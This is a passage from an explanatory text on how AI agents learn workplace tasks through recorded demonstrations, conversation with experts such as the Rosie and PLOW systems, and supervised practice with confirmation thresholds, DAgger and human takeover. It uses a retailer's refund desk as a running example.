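If agents can't complete a task, developers can divide it into milestones and save the computer's state whenever an agent reaches one. One agent furnished a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender but left the glass opaque, so agents in other attempts started from the furnished scene and completed the task. The successful steps then formed a single demonstration, although no agent had completed the whole task in one attempt.

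The largest NorthCUA model, Pro, improved at each stage of training:

| Stage | Training material | Desktop tasks completed | Long desktop tasks fully completed | Web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad imitation | Over 100,000 records with over 4 million steps, plus about 40,000 examples of locating a control on a screen | 75.8% | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| Imitation of selected long tasks | About 3,000 records with 310,000 steps | 85.9% | 27.3% | 69.6% |
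| Reinforcement learning | About 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks | 88.6% | 30.6% | 73.9% |

The second stage used about 3% as many records as the first, yet the share of long tasks that the model finished almost tripled. The second-stage records average about 100 steps, long enough that a 1% error rate per step would make most runs fail. The developers kept a record only if a script confirmed the final result, and they favoured tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. This selection probably explains part of the gain, but how much is unclear, because the model also received more training and the developers don't compare this set with 3,000 ordinary records.

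An example in *NorthCUA Technical Report* shows the kind of behaviour the second stage was meant to teach. A student had images of five exam questions and wanted the papers they came from. Before this stage, the middle-sized model accepted a paper with a similar question on the same topic and earned 10% of the credit after 243 decisions. Afterwards, it matched the exact wording, checked the copied file and earned full credit after 124 decisions. The two runs used different versions of the test data, so the example is only an illustration.

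Using agents as the experts saves labour, though perhaps less than one might expect from the number of steps. If a person needs ten seconds per step, 4 million steps take about 11,000 hours, which would cost a little under $1 million at the $85 an hour that Mercor pays its experts on average. That excludes the cost of preparing tasks and of failed attempts that are thrown away. But agents can demonstrate only what agents can already do, perhaps with hints and repeated attempts.

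The retailer still has to teach an agent it buys the local part of the job, but it may not need to retrain the model. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that matches a person's clicks and typing with what was on the screen. An agent then consults the recording as it writes and revises a reusable set of instructions, so the Observation phase ends with instructions that a clerk can read and correct.

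### What a recording leaves out

As with the professor's calendar program, the record may not include the expert's reasons. Grollman and Jenkins encountered a simple version of this problem with their robot dog. Near the ball, the same sensor readings could mean that the robot was still looking for the ball or that it was already trying to trap it under its chin. The teacher, a hand-written program that a person switched on and off, tracked the difference with an internal variable. The robot had no access to this variable and failed to learn the task until Grollman and Jenkins added it to the recorded inputs and outputs.

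When the expert is human, nobody can just add the missing variable. Xiaomi's developers use a strong model, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the reasoning for each recorded step. The model receives the screenshot and the action, and writes an observation, a plan and a decision that lead to that action. The developers require the decision to follow from the observation and the plan, which rules out some empty justifications. Asking the expert is still more reliable, because the model produces a plausible reason that may differ from the real one. For example, it might write that the clerk refunded the kettle because a photo showed a crack, when she had in fact recognised a faulty batch number.

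The record also omits the options the expert rejected. A clerk may consider sending a replacement, remember that the warehouse has none, and pay a refund. The record contains only the refund, so an agent can't tell whether a replacement would have been nearly as good or a serious mistake. This matters most when the usual action is unavailable and the agent has to choose the next best one.

Emergencies are rare in any ordinary sample. If an organised fraud appears once in 10,000 refund requests, an agent that watches 2,000 requests has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Watching more requests is an inefficient way to find such cases, so it is better to collect them deliberately. Xiaomi's developers gathered about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption, including expired logins, payment checks and CAPTCHAs. The agent learns to close an advertisement, for example, but to stop and return control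 to the user when it meets a CAPTCHA. A retailer can do something similar by having its best fraud investigator work through old cases while the agent records.

The record includes the expert's mistakes. Checking results can remove a refund that went to the wrong account, but not a consistent bad habit. If the clerks are unfairly suspicious of customers from one part of town, the agent will learn the same bias, and the test on held-out cases will mark it correct. Someone has to judge a sample of the clerks' decisions on their merits before the decisions are used as the right answers.

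A learner can surpass its expert by continuing with trial and error after imitation, but a strong example may slow its improvement at first. Banerjee and Racharla found that learners that began by following an expert performed better while learning, but their own policies improved more slowly than those of learners that explored from the start.

### The people being recorded

Recording people at their ordinary work appeals to employers because it takes little of the workers' time. But it can also capture passwords, messages to a doctor, and the private details of customers who never agreed to take part. Xiaomi's developers remove account details, names, phone numbers and order numbers from failed runs in real use of their agent before any annotator sees them. An employer that records whole screens has much more to remove, and software that searches for names and numbers can miss a sentence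 about someone's illness.

Meta became the best-known case in April 2026, when Reuters reported that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train agents for office work. Meta replied that such agents need real examples of how people use computers, that it had safeguards for sensitive content, and that it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. According to Business Insider, employees complained internally and asked how to opt out, and Meta told them they could not on a work laptop.

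Meta's argument about training is sound, because demonstrations from real work contain interruptions and awkward cases that people may leave out when they stage tasks for a recorder. Its assurance about performance reviews is weaker protection than a technical limit, because it restricts how the company uses the recordings but not what they contain. A later manager could change the policy, and a court could demand the files. But a recorder that runs only inside the refund system never captures the message to the doctor.

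The employees also have a financial objection. Specialists who supply material through Mercor earn a fee for it, whereas recorded employees supply it as part of their normal job, possibly to train an agent that will take over some of that job. The employer may be legally right that it already pays for the work and owns the results, but that gives staff little reason to help, and the Observation phase depends on their help. A clerk who resents or fears the recorder can follow the manual to the letter while being recorded, and the agent then learns only what the retailer already had in writing.

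## Teaching the agent through conversation

A recording of the refund desk leaves out the clerk's reasons and the options she rejected. If the agent can ask why she refunded a kettle instead of replacing it, she can explain in one sentence that the warehouse had none. Otherwise, it has to wait for a similar claim on a day when the kettle is in stock to work out the reason.

### What talk adds to watching

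*PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) explains why such conditions are hard to learn by observation. If the clerk's rule is "replace the item if we have one, otherwise pay", each recording shows a replacement or a payment but never the rule. Even with many recordings, the agent has to work out which of the details on the screen determined the clerk's choice. People who talk through their work often mention the condition unprompted.

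Laird, Mohan and colleagues write in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that an agent that has learned only a sequence of steps has trouble when something interrupts it or the task changes slightly, because it doesn't know the goal of each step. They add that demonstrations usually contain only correct behaviour, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which actions are forbidden. For example, a clerk wouldn't demonstrate refunding the same order twice, but she can tell the agent never to do it.

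Conversation can cover cases that haven't happened yet. An organised fraud may never turn up while the agent is watching, but an investigator can describe one in a minute and tell the agent how to respond. For example, if five claims for the same kettle arrive from one street in a week, the agent should stop paying and call the investigator. Conversation also gives the agent and the staff a shared vocabulary. Once the agent knows what the staff mean by "a January return", the staff can use the phrase in later instructions.

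The agent still needs to watch, because much of an expert's skill is tacit. If the agent presses an investigator to say how she spotted a doctored photograph, she may give a wrong reason.

### A lesson with Rosie

*Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) is named for an approach in which an agent learns what a task is, not just how to do it better, by interacting naturally with a person. The paper's best-developed example is Rosie, an agent from John Laird's group at the University of Michigan. Rosie runs on Soar, a general-purpose system of memories and decision rules. An early version controlled a robot arm above a table of foam blocks. Places on the table stood for a pantry, a stove and a garbage bin. The arm could pick things up, put them down, and open or close the pantry.

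Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, describe how the robot Rosie handles the command "store the blue cylinder". Rosie tells from the grammar that "store" is a verb with an object, but finds no such verb in its memory. It creates an entry for "store" with an empty slot for whatever object the speaker names, and links the entry to a new task that it cannot yet perform.

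If "blue" is also new, Rosie has to learn that word too. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2012) describes how. Rosie asks whether the word refers to a colour, a size or a shape. When the teacher answers "colour", Rosie creates a new colour category. The teacher then clicks on a blue object in the camera picture and says that it is blue, and Rosie stores the object's average colour as the first example in that category.

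Rosie next asks what the goal of storing something is. The teacher replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. If Rosie doesn't know the word "in", it asks about that first, and the teacher shows it an object that is in one of the places. Rosie keeps its unfinished questions in a stack, with the newest on top, and goes back to the one below whenever it gets an answer. The teacher therefore doesn't have to remember which words Rosie already knows.

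Rosie now has a goal but no way to achieve it, so it asks for an action. The teacher tells it to open the pantry, and it does. The goal is still unmet, so it asks again. The teacher tells it to move the cylinder to the pantry and, after one more question, to close the pantry. This part of the lesson is close to the Supervised phase because the robot is acting on its surroundings, although the teacher dictates every step.

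Afterwards, Rosie retrieves its record of the starting situation and reruns the steps in an internal simulation. It works out which steps helped to reach the goal, and under what conditions, and saves the result as rules. LEAP learned from engineers' circuits in much the same way. Rosie's rules leave out steps that contributed nothing. If the teacher has the robot put a cylinder in the pantry and then move it to the garbage, the robot learns to do that task by moving the cylinder straight to the garbage.

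The next time someone tells Rosie to store an object it can recognise, it doesn't need to ask any questions. It skips opening the pantry if the door is already open. In simulation, Rosie could store any of four objects from any of four starting situations after one lesson.

Mohan, Mininger and colleagues measured how many examples the robot needed for each kind of word:

| What the teacher taught | Average number of examples | Correct answers or actions |
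|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1 per colour | 100% |
| Sizes | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Shapes | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Prepositions, such as "near" and "behind" | 3.2 per preposition | 94% |
| Verbs, such as "move" and "store" | 1.3 per type of command | 100% |

That is very little teaching, but the tests of colour, size and shape used only 12 objects each, and the robot went through the same objects repeatedly until its answers stopped improving. Its designers had also specified in advance how it would measure colour, size and shape, so it could not have learned a word like "fragile", which none of those measurements captures.

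Later versions learned more than 30 games and puzzles. To learn a sliding-tile puzzle, Rosie asks the teacher which verb describes a legal move, which objects the move involves and what conditions they must meet. It then searches for a solution by itself, so the teacher doesn't have to know one. It can reuse what it learns, such as the meaning of "three in a row", in other games.

Rosie has two weaknesses that matter outside the laboratory. It treats every instruction as correct, so it learns a teacher's mistakes as readily as good rules. It also understands only a restricted form of English. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) conclude that the language of such agents is too limited for people who haven't learned what the agents can understand.

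Teachers also have their own plans for a lesson. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) describes a study in which ten people taught a task to a researcher playing the part of a robot. It criticises earlier systems for organising the conversation mainly around what the robot needs to learn. A teacher may want to give an overview first or test the learner, and a program that treats every remark as an answer to its last question will misunderstand her.

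### Agents that learn concepts, and agents that follow a commentary

Sergei Nirenburg and Marjorie McShane's group built an ontology by hand over three decades and wants its agents to extend it through language. *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue* (Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that defines systemic sclerosis as an autoimmune disease of unknown origin affecting connective tissue. The agent knows every word in the sentence except "systemic" and "sclerosis".

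The agent first creates rough dictionary entries for "systemic" and "sclerosis", with two for "sclerosis" because it could be a thing or an event. It then recognises that the sentence is a definition, treats "systemic sclerosis" as a single term, and creates a new concept for it under AUTOIMMUNE-DISEASE. The new concept inherits everything the ontology contains about autoimmune diseases. To fill in the rest, the agent can search texts, ask a person or, in the newest version of the plan, ask a language model about each property in turn.

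This lesson gives the agent a concept that helps it understand later sentences, but unlike Rosie's lesson, it doesn't teach the agent a skill. The design also depends on the agent starting with a very large amount of knowledge. Without an entry for autoimmune diseases, the agent would have learned much less from the sentence.

Nirenburg and colleagues call their paper a vision, and the experiment they report covers only a small part of it. The group had already built trial systems that learned by reading and by talking to people. For the experiment, they had ChatGPT write sentences about blocks and balls, then used the sentences to link these words to objects in a simulated stacking task. The system then matched new uses of "block" to the right object, but not uses such as "city block". In related work, *Toward Human-Like Robot Learning* presents a working robot that learns through language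 while helping to assemble flat-pack furniture. *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extend an agent's vocabulary, but only with phrases that mean the same as transitive verbs it already knows.

Allen and colleagues built PLOW, a system that learns tasks in a web browser. The user does the task once and describes each step aloud or by typing. Suppose she wants it to find hotels near an address. When she says "an address", PLOW infers from the indefinite article that the address will vary, so it makes the address an input. When she says "put the zip code here", it infers from "the" that the code belongs to the address she already mentioned. If she says "put hotels here" and types "hotels", it treats the word as fixed.

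Loops would be tedious to demonstrate in full, so PLOW does part of the work. The user highlights the search results, says that they are a list, and points to the name of the first hotel. PLOW then extracts and displays the names of all the others. If a row is wrong, the user says so and gives another example. When she shows PLOW the button for the next page, it asks how many results she wants, and it can understand an answer such as "until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

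PLOW had the most realistic test of the three designs. In August 2006, independent evaluators trained 16 people to use it and three rival systems. On tasks the developers had prepared for, what PLOW learned scored an average of 2.82 out of 4. The evaluators then set ten tasks the developers had never seen and gave the participants a working day to teach any of them to any of the systems. Thirteen people used PLOW at least once, while eight used the next most popular system. Participants used PLOW for 30 of the 55 tasks they taught, and its average score of 2.2 was the highest.

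One of the rivals learned entirely by watching, so the result suggests that adding a commentary to a demonstration helps. The scores are weaker evidence than PLOW's popularity, because people chose which tasks to teach with each system and may have given PLOW the easier ones. Teaching was also slow. Sixteen people working all day taught just over three tasks each, which Allen and colleagues attribute to unreliable software and the difficulty of confirming what the program had learned.

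### What language models change

An agent built on a language model can already interpret "store", "in" and "zip code", so it can skip most of Rosie's vocabulary questions. It still has to ask where this household stores its cylinders. It can also propose an answer and let the expert correct it, which takes her less time than explaining the task from scratch.

Laird and others from the Rosie work tested this in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024). Their agent gets many possible answers from a language model and evaluates them against its own situation before using one. With no human help, it completed 77% to 94% of tasks after one learning attempt. It completed all of them when a person oversaw it, and that person mostly had to say yes or no to proposals the agent had already checked.

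Lindes and Skiker propose a similar division of labour for a kitchen robot. A language model would translate ordinary speech into simpler instructions, and a Soar agent would check them against its knowledge of the kitchen. They tried parts of the idea with ChatGPT in three simple experiments but have not yet built the complete robot.

### Growing an agent in use

In *Nurture-First Agent Development*, Zhang (2026) suggests putting an agent to work with very little preparation and letting an expert teach it through their daily conversations. The method is a four-part cycle. The expert and the agent discuss real work, and the agent logs decisions, corrections and reasons in dated files. Every few weeks, someone looks through the logs for patterns, has the expert approve them, and rewrites the approved patterns as reusable reference files. The agent uses those files in its work, which produces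 new conversations and sometimes shows that a pattern was wrong.

The agent's knowledge is stored in three layers. A short set of principles loads at the start of every session, reference files load when a task requires them, and the agent searches the logs as needed. The model doesn't change, so the expert can read and correct what the agent has learned.

Zhang's example is an equity analyst with more than five years' experience who wanted a research assistant for US shares. The agent started with about 400 of the analyst's notes from the previous 18 months. In the first three weeks, the analyst used five conversations to explain a method for evaluating companies that they had never written down in full, and corrected three of the agent's misreadings of the notes. The agent also logged 15 insights, some of which the analyst described as "things I knew but had never articulated".

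One correction concerned a semiconductor company that the agent had rated a "strong buy" because its revenue was growing fast. The analyst objected that chip makers spend so heavily on factories that revenue growth is misleading, and that the agent should give much more weight to free cash flow, the cash left after such spending. The agent's file then gained a rule that multiplies the weight of cash flow by 1.5 and that of revenue growth by 0.7 for such companies. The analyst's quoted remark contains neither number, so someone should have asked the analyst whether they were right.

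Over 12 weeks, the agent's record changed as follows:

| | Weeks 1–3 | After first consolidation | Weeks 9–12 | After second consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses the analyst found useful | 38% | 52% | 71% | 74% |
| Past cases recalled | 2 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Possible biases flagged | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The analyst credited two of the first four bias warnings with improving a decision. The case shows that a busy professional can teach an agent this way for three months and end up with usable files, but it can't show that the method caused the improvement, as Zhang largely acknowledges. The analyst who judged the agent's usefulness had put weeks of effort into it and may have learned to ask it better questions, and there was no second agent to compare it with. About half of the 36-point gain came at the two consolidations, as expected if the files helped, but that would also fit steady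 improvement from longer logs.

In a better test, several analysts would use the same agent with and without the consolidated files, and colleagues would rate its work without knowing which version produced it. Zhang also offers a proof that consolidation never makes the agent's knowledge less valuable. The proof assumes that only well-supported patterns pass the expert's review. This is uncertain in practice, because an expert who shares a bias found in the logs is likely to approve it.

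### When to ask, and how often

A question is worth asking when

p × c × n > q

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, c is the cost of one wrong action, n is the number of cases that the answer will settle, and q is the cost of the expert's time. Suppose a question takes two minutes to answer and the expert's time costs $50 an hour, so q is about $1.70. If the agent is 90% sure and a wrong refund costs $20, the expected loss on a single claim is $2, and asking is barely worthwhile. If the answer will settle 50 claims, the agent should ask even when it is 99% sure, because the expected loss is still $10. The calculation assumes that the agent's confidence is realistic and that nobody would catch the mistake later.

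The agent also has to decide what to ask about. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that asks about whatever it is least sure of. It splits a command to move a jar to Alice's office into parts such as the action, the object and the destination, and keeps a probability for each possible value. After a clarifying answer, it averages the old probability with the one the answer suggests. If it gave Alice's office 40% and the answer suggests 90%, the new figure is 65%. It finishes only when the user has confirmed every part.

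This was thorough but exhausting. In tests with online workers, the untrained robot asked an average of 22.3 questions before it correctly understood a command to move an object. After learning from earlier conversations, it asked 19.6, which is probably still far more than an expert with customers waiting would answer. For deliveries, the average rose from 6.8 to 7.5. Neither change was statistically significant, perhaps because few users completed the tasks correctly. Users' ratings improved significantly, but even the trained robot scored below 4 on a seven-point scale for every kind of task.

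Laird, Gluck and colleagues say agents should avoid questions with obvious answers because a teacher's patience is limited. The refund agent should therefore check the manual and past claims before asking the clerk. It could interrupt her only when it can't continue safely, and save its other questions for ten minutes at the end of her shift. Nirenburg and colleagues' agents similarly stop to learn a new word only if the task depends on it, and otherwise wait until they are idle. If the clerk starts skipping questions or answering in one word, the agent is asking too many.

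Questions about particular cases usually work better than general ones. If the agent asks "How do you decide?", the clerk may just recite the manual. The agent can instead show her two similar claims, one she paid and one she refused, and ask what the difference was, which gives her something definite to explain.

### Checking that the agent understood

PLOW showed what it had learned as a written procedure beside the browser, but its users still had trouble telling whether it had understood them. A summary can seem complete even when it leaves out an important exception, especially to someone who already knows the exception. The list of hotels was a better check because it showed the rule's results, so the user could see which rows were wrong.

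The refund agent can do the same with old claims. After the clerk explains a rule, it picks a few claims she hasn't mentioned and, without looking at the outcomes, tells her what it would do with each. These should include claims just inside and just outside the limit, and at least one that falls under an exception. This takes her a few minutes and risks no money. If the agent gets one wrong, it also learns from her correction.

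### When explanations and practice don't match

Experts can unintentionally describe their own work wrongly. Zhang reports that the first consolidation often exposes differences between an expert's stated method and actual practice. The equity analyst's notes seemed to contain three strategies, but one was actually two that the analyst had never consciously distinguished.

An agent can look for such differences by applying the expert's stated rule to her recorded decisions. Suppose the clerk says that she refuses every claim without a receipt, but the records contain 40 such claims, of which she paid nine. The agent should ask her about the nine. If six came from customers whose orders she could find by name, her stated rule is missing an exception. If two were favours to persistent callers, the retailer has to decide whether the agent should do the same. The last may have been a mistake.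 An agent that copied her decisions would learn the favours and any mistake along with the exception, and one that followed her stated rule would refuse six customers who deserved a refund.

When experts disagree, the agent needs to question them in a similar way, because they may be using a word differently or have different facts. The agent can put the same claims to two clerks separately and ask each for reasons. If one refuses cracked kettles because she thinks the warranty excludes them, someone can check the warranty.

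Some differences will remain. Two equity analysts can reasonably follow different strategies, and each can have an agent that follows theirs. But customers with the same broken kettle should get the same answer, so a manager has to choose one rule for the refund desk and record who chose it and why. Until then, the agent should pass such claims to a person. Averaging the clerks' decisions would produce a policy that neither clerk holds and that the agent could not honestly justify to a customer.

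## Letting the agent act under supervision

Once the refund agent has watched and questioned the clerks, it can start on live claims while a clerk checks its work. In this Supervised phase, it learns from the clerk's responses to its actions, including mistakes that no clerk would have demonstrated. The way they share control affects how much the agent learns and how tiring the work is for the clerk.

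### What happens when the supervisor does nothing

The agent can suggest an action and wait for the clerk to confirm it. It can announce an action and carry it out after a short delay unless she stops it. Or it can act while she watches and stands ready to take over.

| | Agent suggests, person confirms | Agent acts after a delay unless stopped | Agent acts, person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's task when the agent is right | Check and confirm | Check | Watch |
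| Supervisor's task when the agent is wrong | Choose another action | Cancel in time | Take control, repair the damage, hand back |
| Result if nobody is watching | The work waits | The action goes ahead | The agent carries on from its mistake |
| What the agent can learn from | An answer to every case | Cancellations, and silence that it counts as approval | A stretch of expert work that starts from its mistake |

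Confirmation gives the clearest training examples because a person chooses the answer in every case, but the agent's suggestion can influence that choice. A clerk who would have sent a replacement may accept a suggested refund because it is also reasonable, and the agent then records the refund as her answer. The retailer can measure this influence by hiding the suggestion on a few claims until the clerk has entered her own decision. Confirmation also takes a click for every action, however good the agent is, and people who have approved hundreds of good suggestions may start approving out of habit.

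With a delay, the clerk only has to step in when the agent is wrong, but she must still check every action before the delay ends. Her silence is also weaker evidence than a click that the action was right. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and she stops 70% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 good ones and 30 bad ones go through, so about 3% of the silently approved examples are wrong. If she stops only 20% of the mistakes, about 8% are wrong. The agent should record silent approvals separately so that its developers can give them less weight, or discard those from an hour when she was away from her desk.

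Letting the supervisor take over suits tasks where actions come too fast to approve one by one, such as driving or moving a robot arm. The supervisor's corrections also show the agent how to recover from its own mistakes. But the supervisor has to notice trouble without being alerted and then act well in a situation she did not create.

One job can combine all three. The refund agent could search the order history while the clerk watches, send a routine acknowledgement after a 30-second delay, and wait for confirmation before it pays anyone.

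### When to make a suggestion

The professor's calendar program bases its suggestions on how she answered similar invitations. Maes and Kozierok measured the similarity between two invitations as a distance calculated from their features.

For every feature, such as the organiser or the day, the program multiplies the difference between the two values by a weight, then adds up the results. Two values count as similar if the professor has usually responded to them in the same way, so Tuesday may be close to Wednesday but far from Friday. A feature gets a heavy weight if its value in the new invitation has predicted her answers well. If she almost always accepts the director's invitations, the organiser gets a heavier weight when the director sends the invitation than when a student does.

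The program then takes the five nearest invitations and gives each possible answer a score, which is the sum of 1/d for the invitations that received that answer, where d is the distance. It predicts the answer with the highest score and calculates its confidence with the formula introduced earlier:

confidence = (1 − (a/p) ÷ (b/q)) × (p + q)/5

As before, a is the distance to the nearest invitation with the predicted answer, and b is the distance to the nearest one with a different answer. The number of close matches that agree is p, and q is 1 if any close match disagrees. In Kozierok and Maes's experiment, a match was close if its distance was below 12. A negative result counts as zero.

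Suppose the professor has set the "tell-me" threshold, for making suggestions, at 0.4 and the "do-it" threshold, for acting without asking, at 0.8. A student asks to meet on Tuesday. Among the five nearest invitations, she accepted those at distances 4, 6 and 9 and declined those at 7 and 14. Accepting scores 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 0.53, and declining scores 1/7 + 1/14 = 0.21, so the program predicts that she will accept. The invitation at distance 14 is too far away to count towards confidence, which leaves three close matches that agree and one that disagrees:

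(1 − (4/3) ÷ (7/1)) × (3 + 1)/5 = 0.65

This is between the two thresholds, so the program suggests accepting and waits.

Next, a company asks her to a Friday presentation. She declined the invitations at distances 5 and 11, accepted those at 6 and 13, and asked for another time in response to one at 15. Declining wins by 0.29 to 0.24, with 0.07 for another time. Two close matches agree with the prediction and one disagrees:

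(1 − (5/2) ÷ (6/1)) × (2 + 1)/5 = 0.35

This is below the tell-me threshold, so the program makes no suggestion, although she can still ask to see its guess.

The program can also learn why a suggestion was wrong. It keeps ratings of how important the professor considers each colleague and topic. If she accepts an invitation that it predicted she would decline, and says the organiser's importance was a reason, it raises the organiser's rating. It raises the rating more when her action was much more favourable than the predicted one. For instance, cancelling another meeting to attend counts as more favourable than simply accepting.

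Maes and Kozierok also let users teach with invented cases. To have the agent file all messages from one sender in one folder, a user creates a message with only the sender filled in and drags it to the folder. The blank fields match anything. This lets a supervisor teach a rare case without waiting for it to happen.

### How high to set the thresholds

If the program's confidence were a true probability, the do-it threshold would follow from the rule for when a question is worth asking. For a single action, the agent should go ahead without asking when

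confidence > 1 − k/L

Here k is the cost of a check by the supervisor, and L is the cost of a wrong action that nobody checks. If a check takes 10 cents' worth of the professor's time and wrongly accepting a group meeting costs $2, the threshold is 95%. If wrongly refusing the director costs $100, it rises to 99.9%. This is why Maes and Kozierok let users set higher thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse.

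However, their confidence figure isn't a probability, so a value of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of such predictions are right. Kozierok and Maes therefore planned to show users a graph of past predictions, with the confidence of each and whether it was correct. In their simulated tests, the programs learned to make mostly correct predictions and had low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. A graph of 50 predictions can help a user choose a threshold for ordinary meetings, but 50 are too few to show that the program is right 99.9% of the time, so she should keep confirming every answer to the director's invitations.

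Payne, Edwards and Green (1997), in *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, applied the same idea to email. Their agent, Magi, had a low threshold for showing a prediction and a higher one for each kind of action. They reasoned that users can tolerate a message in the wrong mailbox, but that deleting or forwarding one by mistake is more serious. Users could review a list of predictions, confirm the doubtful ones and reject confident ones that were wrong.

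Payne and colleagues tested Magi on 408 messages sorted into 12 mailboxes. One learning method averaged 65% accuracy and the other 57%. But both were almost always right about digests from two of the mailing lists, so a user could sensibly have let Magi file those by itself and confirmed the rest. The test covered only filing, so it did not measure how well higher thresholds would have protected users from wrong deletions.

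### Labelling the agent's own mistakes

Each invitation is a separate decision, so a wrong guess about one doesn't make the next one harder. In longer tasks, errors compound because each mistake can lead the agent into situations that the expert never demonstrated. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", gets the expert's answers in those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It has five steps:

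1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action she would have taken.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order, for example, the clerk labels that screen "go back to the search", and the next policy can learn from that label how to recover. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as the method's main advantage.

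A poor early policy may fail so soon that it reaches few useful situations. DAgger can therefore let the expert take some of the actions. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture as

πₜ = βₜ π* + (1 − βₜ) π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert's policy, π̂ₜ is the agent's policy in round t, and πₜ is the mixture that acts. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability βₜ and the agent chooses it otherwise. The developer lowers β over the rounds until the agent acts alone.

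### Why errors stop multiplying

The bound for behavioural cloning grows with the square of the task length. DAgger avoids this because it measures the agent's error rate in situations the agent itself reaches.

Let ε now be the average rate at which the agent departs from the expert's choice in the situations it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. Suppose the agent does the first nine steps of a task and the expert finishes it. If the agent instead does ten steps before the expert takes over, the only difference is who acts at step ten. The cost is the same if both would choose the same action there, and otherwise it rises by at most u.

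The same comparison works at every step. Adding up all T of them leads from a task done entirely by the expert to one done entirely by the agent:

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

For a task of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the bound for cloning allowed 100 extra failed steps. If the expert can correct any single mistake within three steps, DAgger's bound allows only three. But when a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length, as it does for cloning. For example, DAgger can teach an agent to back out of the wrong customer's order, but not to recover money from a closed account.

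The bound also helps only if ε becomes small, and the agent's situations change whenever its policy does. A new policy avoids some old mistakes, gets further and makes new ones. Retraining on all the data copes with this because, under suitable conditions, it is a *no-regret* method, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen after seeing all the situations. If one policy could match the expert in all the collected situations, DAgger's policies will, on average, come close to matching her in the situations they reached, and at least one of them must do as well as that average.

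*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that other no-regret methods have the same guarantee. One is gradient descent, which slightly adjusts the policy after each new batch of examples and is often used to train complex policies on a lot of data. None of these methods helps if the agent can't see something the expert relies on, such as what the warehouse has in stock.

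Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the agent learned to steer from a person's labels. In Super Mario Bros., it learned from a planning program that played almost perfectly. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games.

Labelling takes a lot of work when the expert is a person. If a refund takes 20 steps and the clerk labels 50 refunds in each of five rounds, she labels 5,000 screens, which takes about seven hours at five seconds each. The retailer also needs a copy of the refund system for these runs, because the agent carries out its own choices even when the clerk would have chosen differently.

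Driving is harder to label because the expert has to say how far she would turn the wheel while the car follows the agent's steering. Drivers normally adjust to the way a car responds, so her labels may differ from what she would do if she were driving.

### Letting a person decide when to take over

Human-gated versions of DAgger solve this problem by giving the expert real control. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues had a person watch the agent drive and take the wheel when it seemed to be getting into danger. The person drove back to safety and then returned control. The researchers added the person's actions during the takeover to the training data and retrained the agent on all the data.

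The method also used the takeovers to estimate when the agent was at risk. It trained several neural networks on the same data and measured how much their proposed actions differed. Large differences suggested an unfamiliar situation. The method then used the level of disagreement when people took over to set a threshold for which situations were unsafe for the agent.

These versions need fewer labels, and the labels are more natural, but the agent learns only from the moments when somebody stepped in. If the driver intervenes two seconds late, the data show how to get back from the edge of the road but not how to avoid it. DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply, because it depends on the expert labeling every situation the agent reaches. How well a human-gated agent learns therefore depends partly on how quickly and consistently its supervisor reacts.

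The agent can also decide when it needs help. In Chernova and Veloso's confidence-based autonomy (2009), a robot asks for a demonstration when its confidence in an action is too low. The supervisor then doesn't have to watch constantly, but the robot won't ask for help when it is confident but wrong. A careful design would let either the robot or the supervisor start a takeover.

In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to do jobs such as inserting memory into a computer's motherboard and assembling furniture. An operator watched each arm practise and took over to correct it when it needed help. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, the arms succeeded almost every time. They succeeded about twice as often on average as robots trained by imitation, and worked 1.8 times as fast.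 The arms also learned from rewards for their own attempts, so human corrections explain only part of the improvement.

In some systems, the expert is another program. *CALM* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot arm to lift boxes too wide for its gripper by holding them between parts of the arm. Three programs were first trained in simulation to move the box into position, grasp it and lift it, using information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact contact forces. The three programs then demonstrated the whole task to a single "student" policy, which had only the measurements available on the real robot, including motor current and a camera's estimate of the box's position. Finally, the student was trained with DAgger, using the programs' corrections in situations that the student itself had reached.

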